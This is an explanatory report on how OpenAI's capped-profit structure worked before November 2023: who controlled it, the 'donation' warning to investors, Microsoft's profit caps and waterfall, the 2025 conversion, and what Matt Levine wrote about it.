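# Matt Levine's Money Stuff on OpenAI's capped-profit structure before November 2023

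## How was OpenAI's capped-profit company set up, and who controlled it?

Money Stuff is a finance newsletter that Matt Levine writes for Bloomberg on weekdays. Levine was a mergers lawyer at Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, then spent four years at Goldman Sachs on a desk that sold equity derivatives to companies, before moving into journalism in 2011. He started the newsletter around February 2015 and had about 500,000 readers a decade later, according to Harvard Magazine's *Matt Levine's Bloomberg Finance Column Makes Money Funny* (2025); Roush (2020), in *Levine*, reported 150,000 subscribers in October 2020. Levine tends to explain financial news by asking what the contract lets each side do and what each side would rather do, often in an invented conversation. In March 2025, for instance, he wrote about a New Jersey shopping mall whose lawyers argued that it was not yet in operation,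 although about five million people had visited it the year before. He imagined a company telling its investors that, under the fine print, it owed them nothing until full commercial operation began.

From 2019, OpenAI did its business through what it called a capped-profit company. A charity controlled the company, and investors and employees could receive no more than an agreed maximum. OpenAI replaced this arrangement with conventional shares on 28 October 2025, according to *Our structure*, a page on its website.

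### Why a charity took investors

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It was incorporated in Delaware on 8 December as OpenAI, Inc., with the stated purpose of funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit. Because a nonprofit has no shares to sell, OpenAI had to find donors, who "never get to see any of it back", as Sutskever said in a talk published as Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023).

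By 2019 OpenAI had raised about $130 million in donations towards a goal of $1 billion, according to a 2024 interview on the podcast 80,000 Hours with Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA's law school. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) described the nonprofit as having a $1 billion endowment, which seems to count pledges as money already received.

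Meanwhile, OpenAI's expected costs had grown. OpenAI (2025), answering a lawsuit by Musk, traced the increase to its work on the video game Dota, where a general learning algorithm kept improving as researchers gave it more computing power. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever came to estimate that they would need $10 billion to develop artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Researchers were expensive too. Sutskever alone earned more than $1.9 million in 2016, Kahn reported, and many rival laboratories belonged to companies with large cloud businesses, which did not have to pay market rates for server time.

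The founders argued about control before any for-profit company existed. According to OpenAI, which Musk later sued, they agreed in 2017 that they needed one, but Musk wanted to hold a majority of the equity, control the board and be chief executive. The other three refused, and Sutskever wrote to him that the goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk left the board in February 2018. In his complaint, Musk alleged that Altman and Brockman had pressed him to turn a charity into a moneymaking business. According to a timeline that OpenAI later published, he was still telling them in December 2018 to raise billions of dollars a year or give up.

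OpenAI formed OpenAI LP, a limited partnership, in Delaware on 19 September 2018, according to its court filing. Brockman and Sutskever announced it on 11 March 2019, and its creation is usually dated to that month. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. OpenAI LP employed around 100 people, most of the organisation's staff. Its first investors included Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019.

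OpenAI wrote at the time that it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance, and Sutskever later called the result unique. Chan Loui found the form itself less unusual. She told 80,000 Hours that charities may own businesses, and gave the example of a charity's spaghetti factory, which pays tax on its profits and passes the rest to the charity. Such subsidiaries usually have few or no outside owners. She thought OpenAI was different because it took so much money from third parties that the money could overwhelm the nonprofit.

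### The entities, from the top down

OpenAI changed the structure between 2019 and 2023, so descriptions from those two years do not match. The simpler 2019 version was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners have a claim on the profits but little or no say in management. OpenAI said in its announcement that the nonprofit was the general partner and that the investors and employees were the limited partners. By November 2023 there were more companies in the chain, and some of the old ones had new names.

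**OpenAI, Inc.**, the nonprofit, stayed at the top of the structure throughout. Nobody owned it, and its board controlled it. In March 2019 the board's eight members were the employees Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and, from outside the company, Hoffman, Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Shivon Zilis and Tasha McCauley. Directors of a nonprofit owe their duties to its charitable purposes, and typically only fellow directors or the state's attorney general can sue to enforce them, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*.

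The nonprofit managed the other companies through **OpenAI GP LLC**, which it wholly owned and controlled, so the company's decisions were ultimately the nonprofit's. In a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Not For Private Gain (2025), a group that includes a former OpenAI employee, quoted OpenAI's June 2023 description of this company as having "the power to control and govern the for-profit subsidiary". For tax purposes, it counted as part of the nonprofit. Partnerships often use a separate company as general partner because a general partner is normally liable for the partnership's debts.

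The nonprofit, the employees and the early investors had their stakes in **the holding company**, which OpenAI GP LLC controlled. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, the law professors Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) identified it as OpenAI LP but could not establish how large a share OpenAI GP LLC held in it. OpenAI stated in court that OpenAI L.P. had become OpenAI OpCo, LLC on 23 January 2023, so the name, at least, was out of date.

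The likelier candidate is OpenAI Holdings, LLC. *OpenAI corporate structure*, a chart with references by a volunteer, Domdomegg, dates that company to 17 March 2023, based on Musk's original complaint. Some employees held their units indirectly, through Aestas Management Company, LLC. A securities filing listed OpenAI GP LLC, the nonprofit's manager, as Aestas's executive officer and director, so it also oversaw the company that held those employees' equity. However, the chart takes most of its ownership links from a November 2025 disclosure, so it is weak evidence for the exact order of the companies two years earlier.

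**OpenAI Global, LLC** was the operating company. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025) describes the holding company as its majority owner and Microsoft as the holder of a minority economic interest, as Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz had a year earlier. OpenAI GP LLC managed this company as well. OpenAI formed OpenAI Global on 28 December 2022, less than four weeks before 23 January 2023, when OpenAI and Microsoft extended their agreement and OpenAI L.P. changed its form. The dates suggest that OpenAI restructured these companies with the Microsoft deal in mind, although this is an inference. Microsoft's first $1 billion, in 2019, had gone to OpenAI L.P.

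Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI's website called Microsoft a "minority owner" during this period, and that the company clarified only in December 2023 that Microsoft had an interest in the profits. She and her colleagues suspected that questions from antitrust authorities had prompted the change. The wording makes little difference to the question of control, because Microsoft did not manage OpenAI Global under either description.

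### Votes and money

The nonprofit's board controlled the companies beneath it through OpenAI GP LLC. Profits were to go to Microsoft, investors and employees until each had reached the agreed cap, with the nonprofit entitled to whatever was left. An investor could in principle have held most of the claims on profit and still have had no vote on who ran the company. Sutskever told his Stanford eCorner audience that equity in OpenAI was better understood as a bond, because the company would owe its holders only a finite sum. He was talking about money, but the comparison also applies to votes, since bondholders do not ordinarily elect directors.

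In an ordinary start-up, founders, employees and venture capital funds hold shares, the shareholders elect the board, and the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive. The shareholders' control is indirect. The Delaware Supreme Court, in a passage quoted in Not For Private Gain, observed that corporate law gives them only the power to elect directors, sometimes to remove them, and to accept or reject fundamental transactions that the directors propose. Still, shareholders with most of the votes can replace a board they dislike. OpenAI's investors could not do this, because the board that controlled the company belonged to a charity, which had no shareholders.

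Brockman told Kahn in July 2019 that Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not yet filled it. One seat on a board of about eight would have given Microsoft a say in decisions and access to information, but not control.

OpenAI's contracts also put its mission ahead of profit. Investors and employees in OpenAI LP signed agreements that the partnership's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the principles behind its mission, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. The operating agreement of the later LLC, which set its members' rights, likewise placed the mission above any obligation to make a profit, and it advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". These clauses mattered legally because the managers of a business normally have to look after its owners' financial interests, and these owners had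 agreed in advance that the mission took precedence.

A director with a large stake in the for-profit partnership might have been tempted to favour payouts over the mission, so OpenAI adopted two rules. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at any one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI named decisions about payouts to investors and employees as one example. On the board of March 2019, at most three of the eight directors could hold stakes, and any who did could not have voted on whether to pay investors or spend the money on safety research.

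The effectiveness of the rules depended on how they defined a stake. Sutskever said in April 2023 that Altman held no equity, while the other founders did. OpenAI counted directors as independent if they had no equity in the company, but Chan Loui pointed out that Altman had many interests in OpenAI's business partners, so he was hardly independent in the everyday sense. Hoffman's position was also awkward in 2019, when he sat on the board while his charitable foundation was among the first investors. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether the foundation's stake counted as his.

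Lawyers who have studied the structure largely agree that the nonprofit's board had full formal control. They disagree with OpenAI's founders about how much that control meant in practice. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a *Harvard Law Review* chapter, argues that OpenAI guarded against the wrong people, because it weakened shareholders but gave a share of future profits to its employees and to Microsoft, its supplier of computing power, both hard to do without. The nonprofit also had far fewer resources than the business it controlled. It reported about $19 million in assets for 2022, according to Chan Loui, while the press valued the business at $80 billion to $90 billion around the end of 2023. Both arguments were made with hindsight, and the chapter relies heavily on what happened in November 2023.

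In June 2023, Altman presented the board's authority over him as a safeguard, saying, "The board can fire me and I think that's important." The board dismissed him on 17 November 2023.

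## What did Levine write about the structure, and did he quote the donation warning?

Levine is not known to have written about OpenAI's structure in Money Stuff, or to have quoted the donation warning, before Altman's dismissal. He may have done so, since he wrote on most weekdays and Bloomberg shows non-subscribers only the opening lines of many columns. The dates on which OpenAI published its warnings limit what he could have quoted.

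### What OpenAI warned investors about

Some of the risks in the notice in OpenAI Global, LLC's operating agreement were ordinary ones that start-up investors already know. OpenAI called the investment high-risk and told investors that they could lose their capital and never see a return. In *Silicon Valley Is On Drugs* (2023), a column about venture capital, Levine described investors who back founders with wild ideas. Many of the companies fail and some are frauds, but one or two may succeed enough to make up for the others.

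OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for a related company in which employees held interests, contains other warnings that private companies routinely include. No securities regulator had approved the interests, OpenAI had not registered them for public sale, and holders could not freely transfer them.

The advice to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation" was much stranger. OpenAI's reason was that it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Risk disclosures usually list ways a business could fail, but this one is about what could happen if OpenAI succeeded. It might build AGI, earn enormous profits and pay every investor in full, and the investors might then find that money no longer mattered much. OpenAI didn't explain in the notice how this would happen. Altman gave some idea of his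 thinking in September 2022, when he told the podcaster Guy Raz that he was "very pro-capitalism" but that AGI was "sort of an exception to that". Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot* recounts the exchange.

The investor still received a claim on profits, so the phrase did not turn the investment into a gift. OpenAI also had donors, but according to its 2020 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, contributions to the nonprofit fell from $33.6 million in 2019 to $2.7 million in 2020, the first full year after it announced OpenAI LP.

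The clause that put the mission ahead of profit was also unusual, and it had more legal force. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI used the operating agreement to create a contractual duty to advance the charitable mission above everything else. When OpenAI announced the partnership in March 2019, it gave an example of how this might affect investors. It said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values to avoid a competitive race to AGI, even if its investors received reduced payouts or none.

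Finally, OpenAI wrote that the company might never make a profit, was "under no obligation to do so", and could put all of its cash flow back into research. Growing companies often pay no dividends for years, and their shareholders seldom mind if they can sell their shares for more than they paid. But people covered by the Aestas contract could get money out only if the company distributed profits or allowed a sale. They needed the company's consent to sell or withdraw, and withdrawing did not entitle them to any payment. A member who withdrew, for example after leaving OpenAI, lost all their units unless they signed a release of legal claims within 60 days.

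The notice at the front of the Aestas contract included the clauses about the mission and profit, but not the line about a donation. OpenAI did not explain the difference. Perhaps its lawyers saw little sense in asking employees to treat their units as a donation when employees earned those units through their work, normally over four years.

### When the warnings became public

The warning for OpenAI LP came first, in the announcement of 11 March 2019. OpenAI wrote that its paperwork for investors and employees started with "big purple boxes", and it reproduced one as a picture. From that day, Levine could have written about a company that asked its investors to put its charter before their returns. The text of the announcement did not mention a donation, so it does not show whether the partnership's paperwork already included the donation warning.

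The familiar version of the donation warning names OpenAI Global, LLC, which did not exist until the end of December 2022, so a column from 2019 to 2021 cannot have quoted that version.

It is less clear when the donation warning became public. OpenAI published a description of its structure in June 2023 that may have included it, but OpenAI's page on the subject now describes the October 2025 arrangement. That September, Levy (2023) mentioned an "exit contingency" in OpenAI's financial documents in the WIRED article *What OpenAI Really Wants*. This may refer to the clause about money after AGI. The warning was public by 2024, when Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz quoted it in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*.

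Levine therefore had less than eleven months to quote the later version before the board dismissed Altman. If OpenAI first published that version in June 2023, he had less than six months.

### Levine's columns up to 17 November 2023

The only passage by Levine on AI found from before the crisis dates from 3 May 2023, and Willison quoted it on his blog in *3 items tagged “mattlevine”*. Levine was writing about shareholders who might sue a company because AI had damaged its business. He thought they could hardly complain yet that they had not been warned, since ChatGPT had become important so quickly. But he added that "now everyone is on notice", and that companies that still did not warn their shareholders could expect lawsuits.

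This passage shows Levine treating AI as a question of what a company must tell its investors, but it concerns companies that AI might harm, so it is not evidence of what he thought about OpenAI. OpenAI's position was almost the reverse of the one he described. Its investors had agreed in writing that they might get nothing, so they would have found it difficult to argue later that they had not been warned.

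Levine's *Silicon Valley Is On Drugs* followed on 27 June 2023. It opens with a numbered model of how venture capital works, a format he later used for OpenAI, but it is about start-ups in general. The next Levine passage that Willison quoted is from 20 November 2023, three days after the dismissal, so it falls outside the period this report covers.

Two columns are very little evidence, since Levine could have discussed the structure on any of the about 1,200 weekdays between the announcement of OpenAI LP and Altman's dismissal. But a claim that he repeatedly quoted the donation warning in those years needs at least one dated column to support it, and so far there is none.

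### What he wrote later

By October 2024, OpenAI was planning to become a more conventional company, and its investors needed to know how much of it they would own. Levine discussed this in *Who Owns OpenAI?*, published on 21 October. He began with a Wall Street Journal report on how Microsoft's nearly $14 billion investment in a nonprofit should translate into equity in a for-profit company.

In *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* (6 May 2025), Levine wrote, "I have always had a dumb simple model" of the structure. In this model, a nonprofit with the mission of building safe AGI for the benefit of humanity controls OpenAI. A for-profit company employs the staff, raises the money, builds the models and sells them. Its ownership is complicated because employees, venture capitalists and Microsoft are entitled to different cash flows from its future profits, which until recently were all capped.

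The model is a good simplification. It reduces a chain of several companies to two and separates control from the right to receive money, the distinction that mattered most to an investor. It also treats the investors' interests as claims on future cash, much as Sutskever did when he compared OpenAI's equity to a bond.

But Levine was recalling his view when he wrote "I have always had" in May 2025, almost 18 months after the crisis. He may have held the view earlier without publishing it, or meant only that he had held it since November 2023, when OpenAI's structure became a major news story. The model also can't go back to the beginning in exactly this form, because it includes a company that sells AI to consumers and businesses, and in March 2019 OpenAI wrote that it was concentrating on new technology and not on commercial products.

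Levine has also returned several times to Altman's 2019 answer to a question about how OpenAI would make money, which he quoted in *OpenAI Has a Business Plan* (2025), his 15 October column. Altman said that OpenAI had never had any revenue, had no plans to make any and did not know how it might one day do so. It had made "a soft promise to investors" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to "figure out a way to generate an investment return". When the audience laughed, Altman said that they were welcome to, and that it sounded like an episode of the television comedy Silicon Valley, but that it was "what I actually believe is gonna happen" (AI Now Institute, 2024).

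OpenAI had already described the same plan, more drily, in its March 2019 announcement, where it wrote that it hoped to work out how to create a return only after it had created safe AGI. So Altman was describing the company's stated position, and the investors who came in that year could have known about it.

The AI Now Institute takes his remark as evidence that OpenAI had no business model before it released the image generator DALL-E and then ChatGPT. This is slightly too strong, because OpenAI was already giving approved developers access to its models in 2020, although it described this in that year's tax return as a way to explore the technology's strengths and limits.

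Levine summarized the plan as "We will create God and then ask it for money". He repeated the line on 1 December 2025 in *OpenAI Will Own Some Users* (2025) without dating it, so it cannot be placed before the November 2023 crisis either. He also recalled joking in his October column, when OpenAI was apparently moving into advertising, affiliate shopping links and pornography, that a language model trained on the internet would come up with exactly those ideas. His summary is funnier and a little less precise than what Altman said. Altman was talking about a promise to investors, which was much vaguer than the profit claims in their contracts.

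### Was the donation warning serious?

It is easy to read the warning as a joke that both sides understood, in which OpenAI told rich investors to think of themselves as donors while they still expected to make a fortune. Their behaviour fits this reading fairly well. OpenAI agreed a maximum return with each of its limited partners in advance, which would be unnecessary for a gift. Fortune (2023) reported that some investors had bought their shares through tender offers, in which a buyer offers to purchase shares from existing holders. If the sellers are employees, the money goes to them instead of OpenAI, so it is hard to see the purchase as a donation.

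Later investors asked for more protection. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, pledged $30 billion in 2025, to be reduced by $10 billion if OpenAI did not convert to a for-profit company by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI. No donor would have asked for that condition, but OpenAI was a far bigger business by then, so SoftBank's terms are poor evidence of what Microsoft or Khosla Ventures expected in 2019.

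The nonprofit's tax return for 2021 is better evidence that OpenAI itself meant what it wrote, at least about the mission. A charity that goes into business with private investors can endanger its tax exemption if it runs the business for their benefit. In the return, OpenAI told the Internal Revenue Service that it had taken "extensive steps" to protect its exempt status. It kept control and required the partnership agreement to put its exempt purposes ahead of maximising profits for the other participants. The partnership's contracts with the nonprofit also had to be at arm's length or on terms better for the nonprofit. Because OpenAI relied on the mission's priority in its dealings with the tax authorities, it had good reason to make sure that investors had accepted that priority.

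The sentence about a donation had less legal effect. An investor who had agreed that the mission came first and that the company need never make a profit gave up nothing more by agreeing to treat the investment as a donation. The sentence may only have been a vivid way to get people to read the rest. Still, in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz treat it as part of a structure intended to make the whole enterprise serve charitable purposes above all. The journalist Garrison Lovely also takes the part about money seriously. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi quotes him on estimates that AGI could be worth quadrillions of dollars. Lovely concedes that these sound like fantasy, but points out that OpenAI did much to create the fantasy with lines like this one.

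In January 2024 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked California's attorney general to investigate whether OpenAI's nonprofit had come under the effective control of the business it was supposed to run. Aprill and her colleagues also warned that the structure would be worthless unless the directors did their duty. These are serious concerns about whether OpenAI kept to its own notice, but a company can give its investors an honest warning and later fail to live up to it.

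In November 2023 the board did what the documents allowed. An investor told Fortune that OpenAI had not told investors about the change of chief executive, and none of those who had bought through tender offers had a board seat. The news surprised them, but that does not mean they had misunderstood the terms. The warning looks like a real notice that the charity came first, given to people who mostly expected to make money anyway. They could accept the charity's priority and still bet that it would want a very profitable company.

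## How much could investors and Microsoft earn?

OpenAI asked its investors to think of themselves as donors, but it also gave them a chance to earn enormous sums. Early investors' profits were capped at 100 times their investment, so one who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, in an example from Axios' *How a Silicon Valley nonprofit became worth billions*. The investor would get that much only if OpenAI made enough profit. If the investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. A shareholder in an ordinary start-up would keep all $3 billion.

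### Who had a cap of 100 times

In its March 2019 announcement, OpenAI gave a cap of 100 times their investment only for first-round investors. It negotiated a cap with each limited partner in advance and expected later investors to accept lower multiples, because they would be taking less risk. Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits now". Writers have often applied the 100-times cap to every investor, as The Economist did in 2023.

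Microsoft's terms fit that description. Its reported maximum of $92 billion is about seven times the $13 billion invested. At that multiple, the investor with $10 million could take out about $71 million.

Even a lower multiple could leave a very high cap. GeekWire found a July 2019 email from Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, among documents from Musk's lawsuit. Hood told colleagues that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies", presumably comparing it with their market values. She doubted that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to make its real money from Azure, its cloud computing business.

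Others worried that OpenAI might loosen the caps later. The day after the announcement, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan wrote *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, which he did not publish widely until 2020. He asked what would stop the 100x cap from becoming 1,000x, since OpenAI had already restructured once. He still thought the plan made sense for people who believed that AGI might come soon.

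In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI did not confirm this at the time, but evidence from Musk's trial supports it. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) describes a memo that Microsoft's management sent to its board in January 2023. The memo put Microsoft's "target redemption amount" at $92 billion, which would rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it.

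Leaving inflation aside, four increases of 20% would take $92 billion to about $191 billion, and ten would take it to about $570 billion. If the same rule applied to the first investors, their cap would pass 1,000 times their investment with the thirteenth increase, in 2037. Irpan's guess was therefore quite good, although OpenAI dropped the caps long before 2037.

### The profit waterfall

A profit waterfall is the order and proportions in which a company pays its profits to different claimants. Journalists at Fortune saw documents about OpenAI's waterfall in January 2023, while Microsoft was completing its largest investment. Fortune (2023) published the first details, and Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, gave a fuller account two weeks later. The nonprofit's 2% comes from a report by the news site Semafor, which Mathews and Kahn (2023), in *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion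 investment in OpenAI, sources say*, repeated. Together these accounts describe four stages:

1. OpenAI would first repay the money that its "first close partners" had put in. Fortune could not establish who they were, but suggested Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's foundation as possibilities.
2. Microsoft would then receive 75% of the profits until it had recovered its $13 billion.
3. After that, Microsoft would receive 49%, other investors and employees another 49%, and the nonprofit 2%.
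4. Microsoft's share would end at $92 billion, and the share of the other investors and employees at about $150 billion. Each share would then pass to the nonprofit, which would receive all the profits once both groups had reached their caps.

OpenAI was far from reaching the first stage. It expected to lose more than $508 million in 2022, according to the same documents, and it had not forecast when it would make a profit.

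The calculation for Microsoft assumes that it invests the full $13 billion, that the $92 billion includes this sum, and that the cap never rises. It also ignores the first stage, which was probably small. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85% of the limited partners' contributions in 2019, so the other limited partners had put in less than $200 million in total.

Microsoft first gets 75 cents of each dollar of profit, so it recovers $13 billion once OpenAI has made about $17.3 billion ($13 billion ÷ 0.75). It then gets 49 cents of each dollar until it has received another $79 billion, which takes a further $161 billion of profits. Microsoft's share therefore ends when OpenAI's cumulative profits reach about $179 billion.

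| OpenAI's total profits | Microsoft's total | Microsoft's part of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| $17.3 billion | $13 billion | 75% |
| $100 billion | $53.5 billion | 53.5% |
| $179 billion | $92 billion | 51.5% |
| $500 billion | $92 billion | 18.4% |
| $1 trillion | $92 billion | 9.2% |

Kahn wrote that Microsoft would keep its 49% until it earned "a profit of $92 billion", which could mean $92 billion on top of the money it had invested. In that case Microsoft would receive $105 billion, and its share would end once total profits reached about $205 billion. If profits reached $1 trillion, Microsoft would get 10.5% of them. It seems more likely that the $92 billion includes the investment, because a redemption amount is normally the whole sum that pays off a claim.

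Under either reading, the cap did little for the nonprofit unless OpenAI became very profitable. By the time Microsoft had its $92 billion, the nonprofit's 2% would have brought in only about $3 billion. But $179 billion was not an absurd amount for a successful technology company to earn. Microsoft had made $85 billion before tax in the previous twelve months, Kahn reported, so it was earning about that much every two years.

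### Levine's $272 billion

Levine wrote about these payments after the crisis, in an October 2024 column that opened with an item titled "Waterfall". A year later, Zvi wrote that Levine had estimated that the old profit cap went up to about $272 billion. That figure is the total profit at which Microsoft's share would end, under a cap that Levine assumed, so it should be compared with the $179 billion in the example above rather than the $92 billion in Fortune's documents.

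Working backwards through the profit waterfall gives a rough estimate of the cap Levine assumed. If Microsoft's share ended once profits reached $272 billion, Microsoft would have received about $138 billion. That is close to ten times the investment of nearly $14 billion that Levine cited in that October 2024 column, so he may have started from a cap of ten times. OpenAI never disclosed $272 billion as a contract term, and this reconstruction is not evidence of what Levine thought in 2023.

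The number is also easy to confuse with one from Musk's trial. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay all its investors their target amounts. His total covers everyone's caps, including a small one for the nonprofit, while Levine's number is about when Microsoft would stop being paid.

### What Microsoft had, and what it did not

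After its first $1 billion, Microsoft agreed in March 2021 to invest up to $2 billion more. It did not disclose this until January 2023, when it announced the $10 billion deal. Bass (2023) reported in *It’s raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI* that Microsoft would spread the $10 billion over several years and provide much of it as computing on Azure, which remained OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

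Microsoft was both OpenAI's largest investor and its main supplier. The Decoder (2023) pointed out that outsiders did not know whether OpenAI's spending on Azure would count towards the money Microsoft had to recover, which makes the worked example less certain. If the spending counted, Microsoft's share would have dropped from 75% to 49% sooner.

Microsoft also had exclusive rights to commercialise OpenAI's technology, and the 2023 agreement let it place 20 of its engineers at OpenAI, about one in ten of the engineers there. In February 2021, Altman told Microsoft's negotiators that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

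But none of this gave Microsoft control of the nonprofit's board. Kahn wrote in January 2023 that OpenAI was in essence "lending the company to Microsoft", which describes where the profits would go. The next day Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT*, wrongly claimed that OpenAI would effectively have to hand over control until it had paid Microsoft back. Mathews and Kahn had already reported that the nonprofit's board kept control.

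Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who worked on the deal, later testified that the company had "zero voting rights". That was true of the board, but Microsoft could block some important decisions. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that GeekWire described, limited partners who had contributed most of the money had to approve "Major Decisions", which included changing the company's structure, distributing money to partners, and merging or dissolving the company. Microsoft had made 85% of the contributions, so it effectively had a veto over these decisions, though it could not appoint or dismiss OpenAI's chief executive.

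Until December 2023, OpenAI added to the confusion by calling Microsoft a "minority owner." It then began describing Microsoft's interest as a share of profits, which was more accurate because Microsoft's claim would end once OpenAI had paid it a fixed multiple of its investment.

It also suited Microsoft. When American and European regulators looked into its ties to OpenAI, Microsoft argued that it owned none of the company and only had an agreement to receive capped profits, Semafor reported. The argument was correct, but it left out the veto and the computing, which a competition authority might care about more than the legal name of the investment.

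### The end of the caps

OpenAI removed the caps on 28 October 2025, when it turned its for-profit business into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a company with shareholders and a stated public purpose. Fortune (2025) reported that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would still control it. Microsoft exchanged its claim on profits for about 27% of the shares, which OpenAI valued at around $135 billion. The nonprofit received 26% and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

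Microsoft's new stake was already worth more than its old profit cap of $92 billion, and more than the roughly $110 billion the cap would have reached after one 20% increase. The comparison is rough, since shares can lose value and Microsoft would have collected its capped profits over many years. Still, it suggests that the caps had become a real limit, six years after Hood dismissed them.

OpenAI presented the change as a large gain for the nonprofit. Its board chair, Taylor, wrote in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* in September 2025 that the stake would be worth more than $100 billion and would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations in the world. He added that the change would let OpenAI raise the money its mission required.

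Critics replied that the nonprofit had given up something worth far more. Zvi estimated the loss at more than $250 billion, and possibly more than $500 billion. The Midas Project, a watchdog group he quoted, cited Brockman's earlier statement that "all but a fraction" of the value would return to the world if OpenAI succeeded. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received most of any enormous profit.

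How much the nonprofit lost depends mainly on how profitable OpenAI becomes. Schizer's total of $275 billion included about $6 billion for the nonprofit, so everyone else's caps came to about $269 billion. If OpenAI made $1 trillion in profits over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have received about $731 billion under the old arrangement, compared with $260 billion from a 26% share. The two arrangements would give it about the same at total profits of roughly $360 billion, and below that it does better with the 26% share.

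These calculations leave out investors who joined after 2023 and assume that the caps stayed fixed. If every cap had risen by 20% four times, the two arrangements would have been equal at profits of about $750 billion. The yearly increases weaken Zvi's estimate somewhat, because the nonprofit's claim was already shrinking before the nonprofit gave it up in 2025.

Schizer argued that the nonprofit had made a poor bargain in 2023. The agreement valued its contribution of intellectual property at $60.8 million and capped its return at 100 times that, or $6.08 billion. Microsoft's target was about 15 times as large, and Schizer asked whether Microsoft's contribution had been worth so much more. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered questions about the $92 billion by saying that the return could also have been "zero", and that Microsoft had spent heavily on computing beyond the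 $13 billion. Schizer's and Nadella's points are both reasonable, although Nadella's justifies a high return for Microsoft without explaining why the nonprofit's should have been so low.

No one could reliably price the nonprofit's claim. A charity must use its assets for its charitable purpose, so a buyer who wants them for private gain has to pay their full market value. When investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in 2024, experts could not say whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*.

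Zvi also doubted that OpenAI had to remove the caps from old investments to attract new ones. It could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and kept the caps on Microsoft and the other existing investors. This is probably his best argument, but OpenAI could not restructure without Microsoft's approval, and Microsoft had little reason to approve a deal that kept its own cap while new investors had none. OpenAI also needed to restructure by the end of 2025 to secure the financing led by SoftBank.

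The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the restructuring after OpenAI accepted conditions on safety and the nonprofit's control. In May 2026, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI in Musk's lawsuit, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The verdict did not include a value for the profits the nonprofit had given up.
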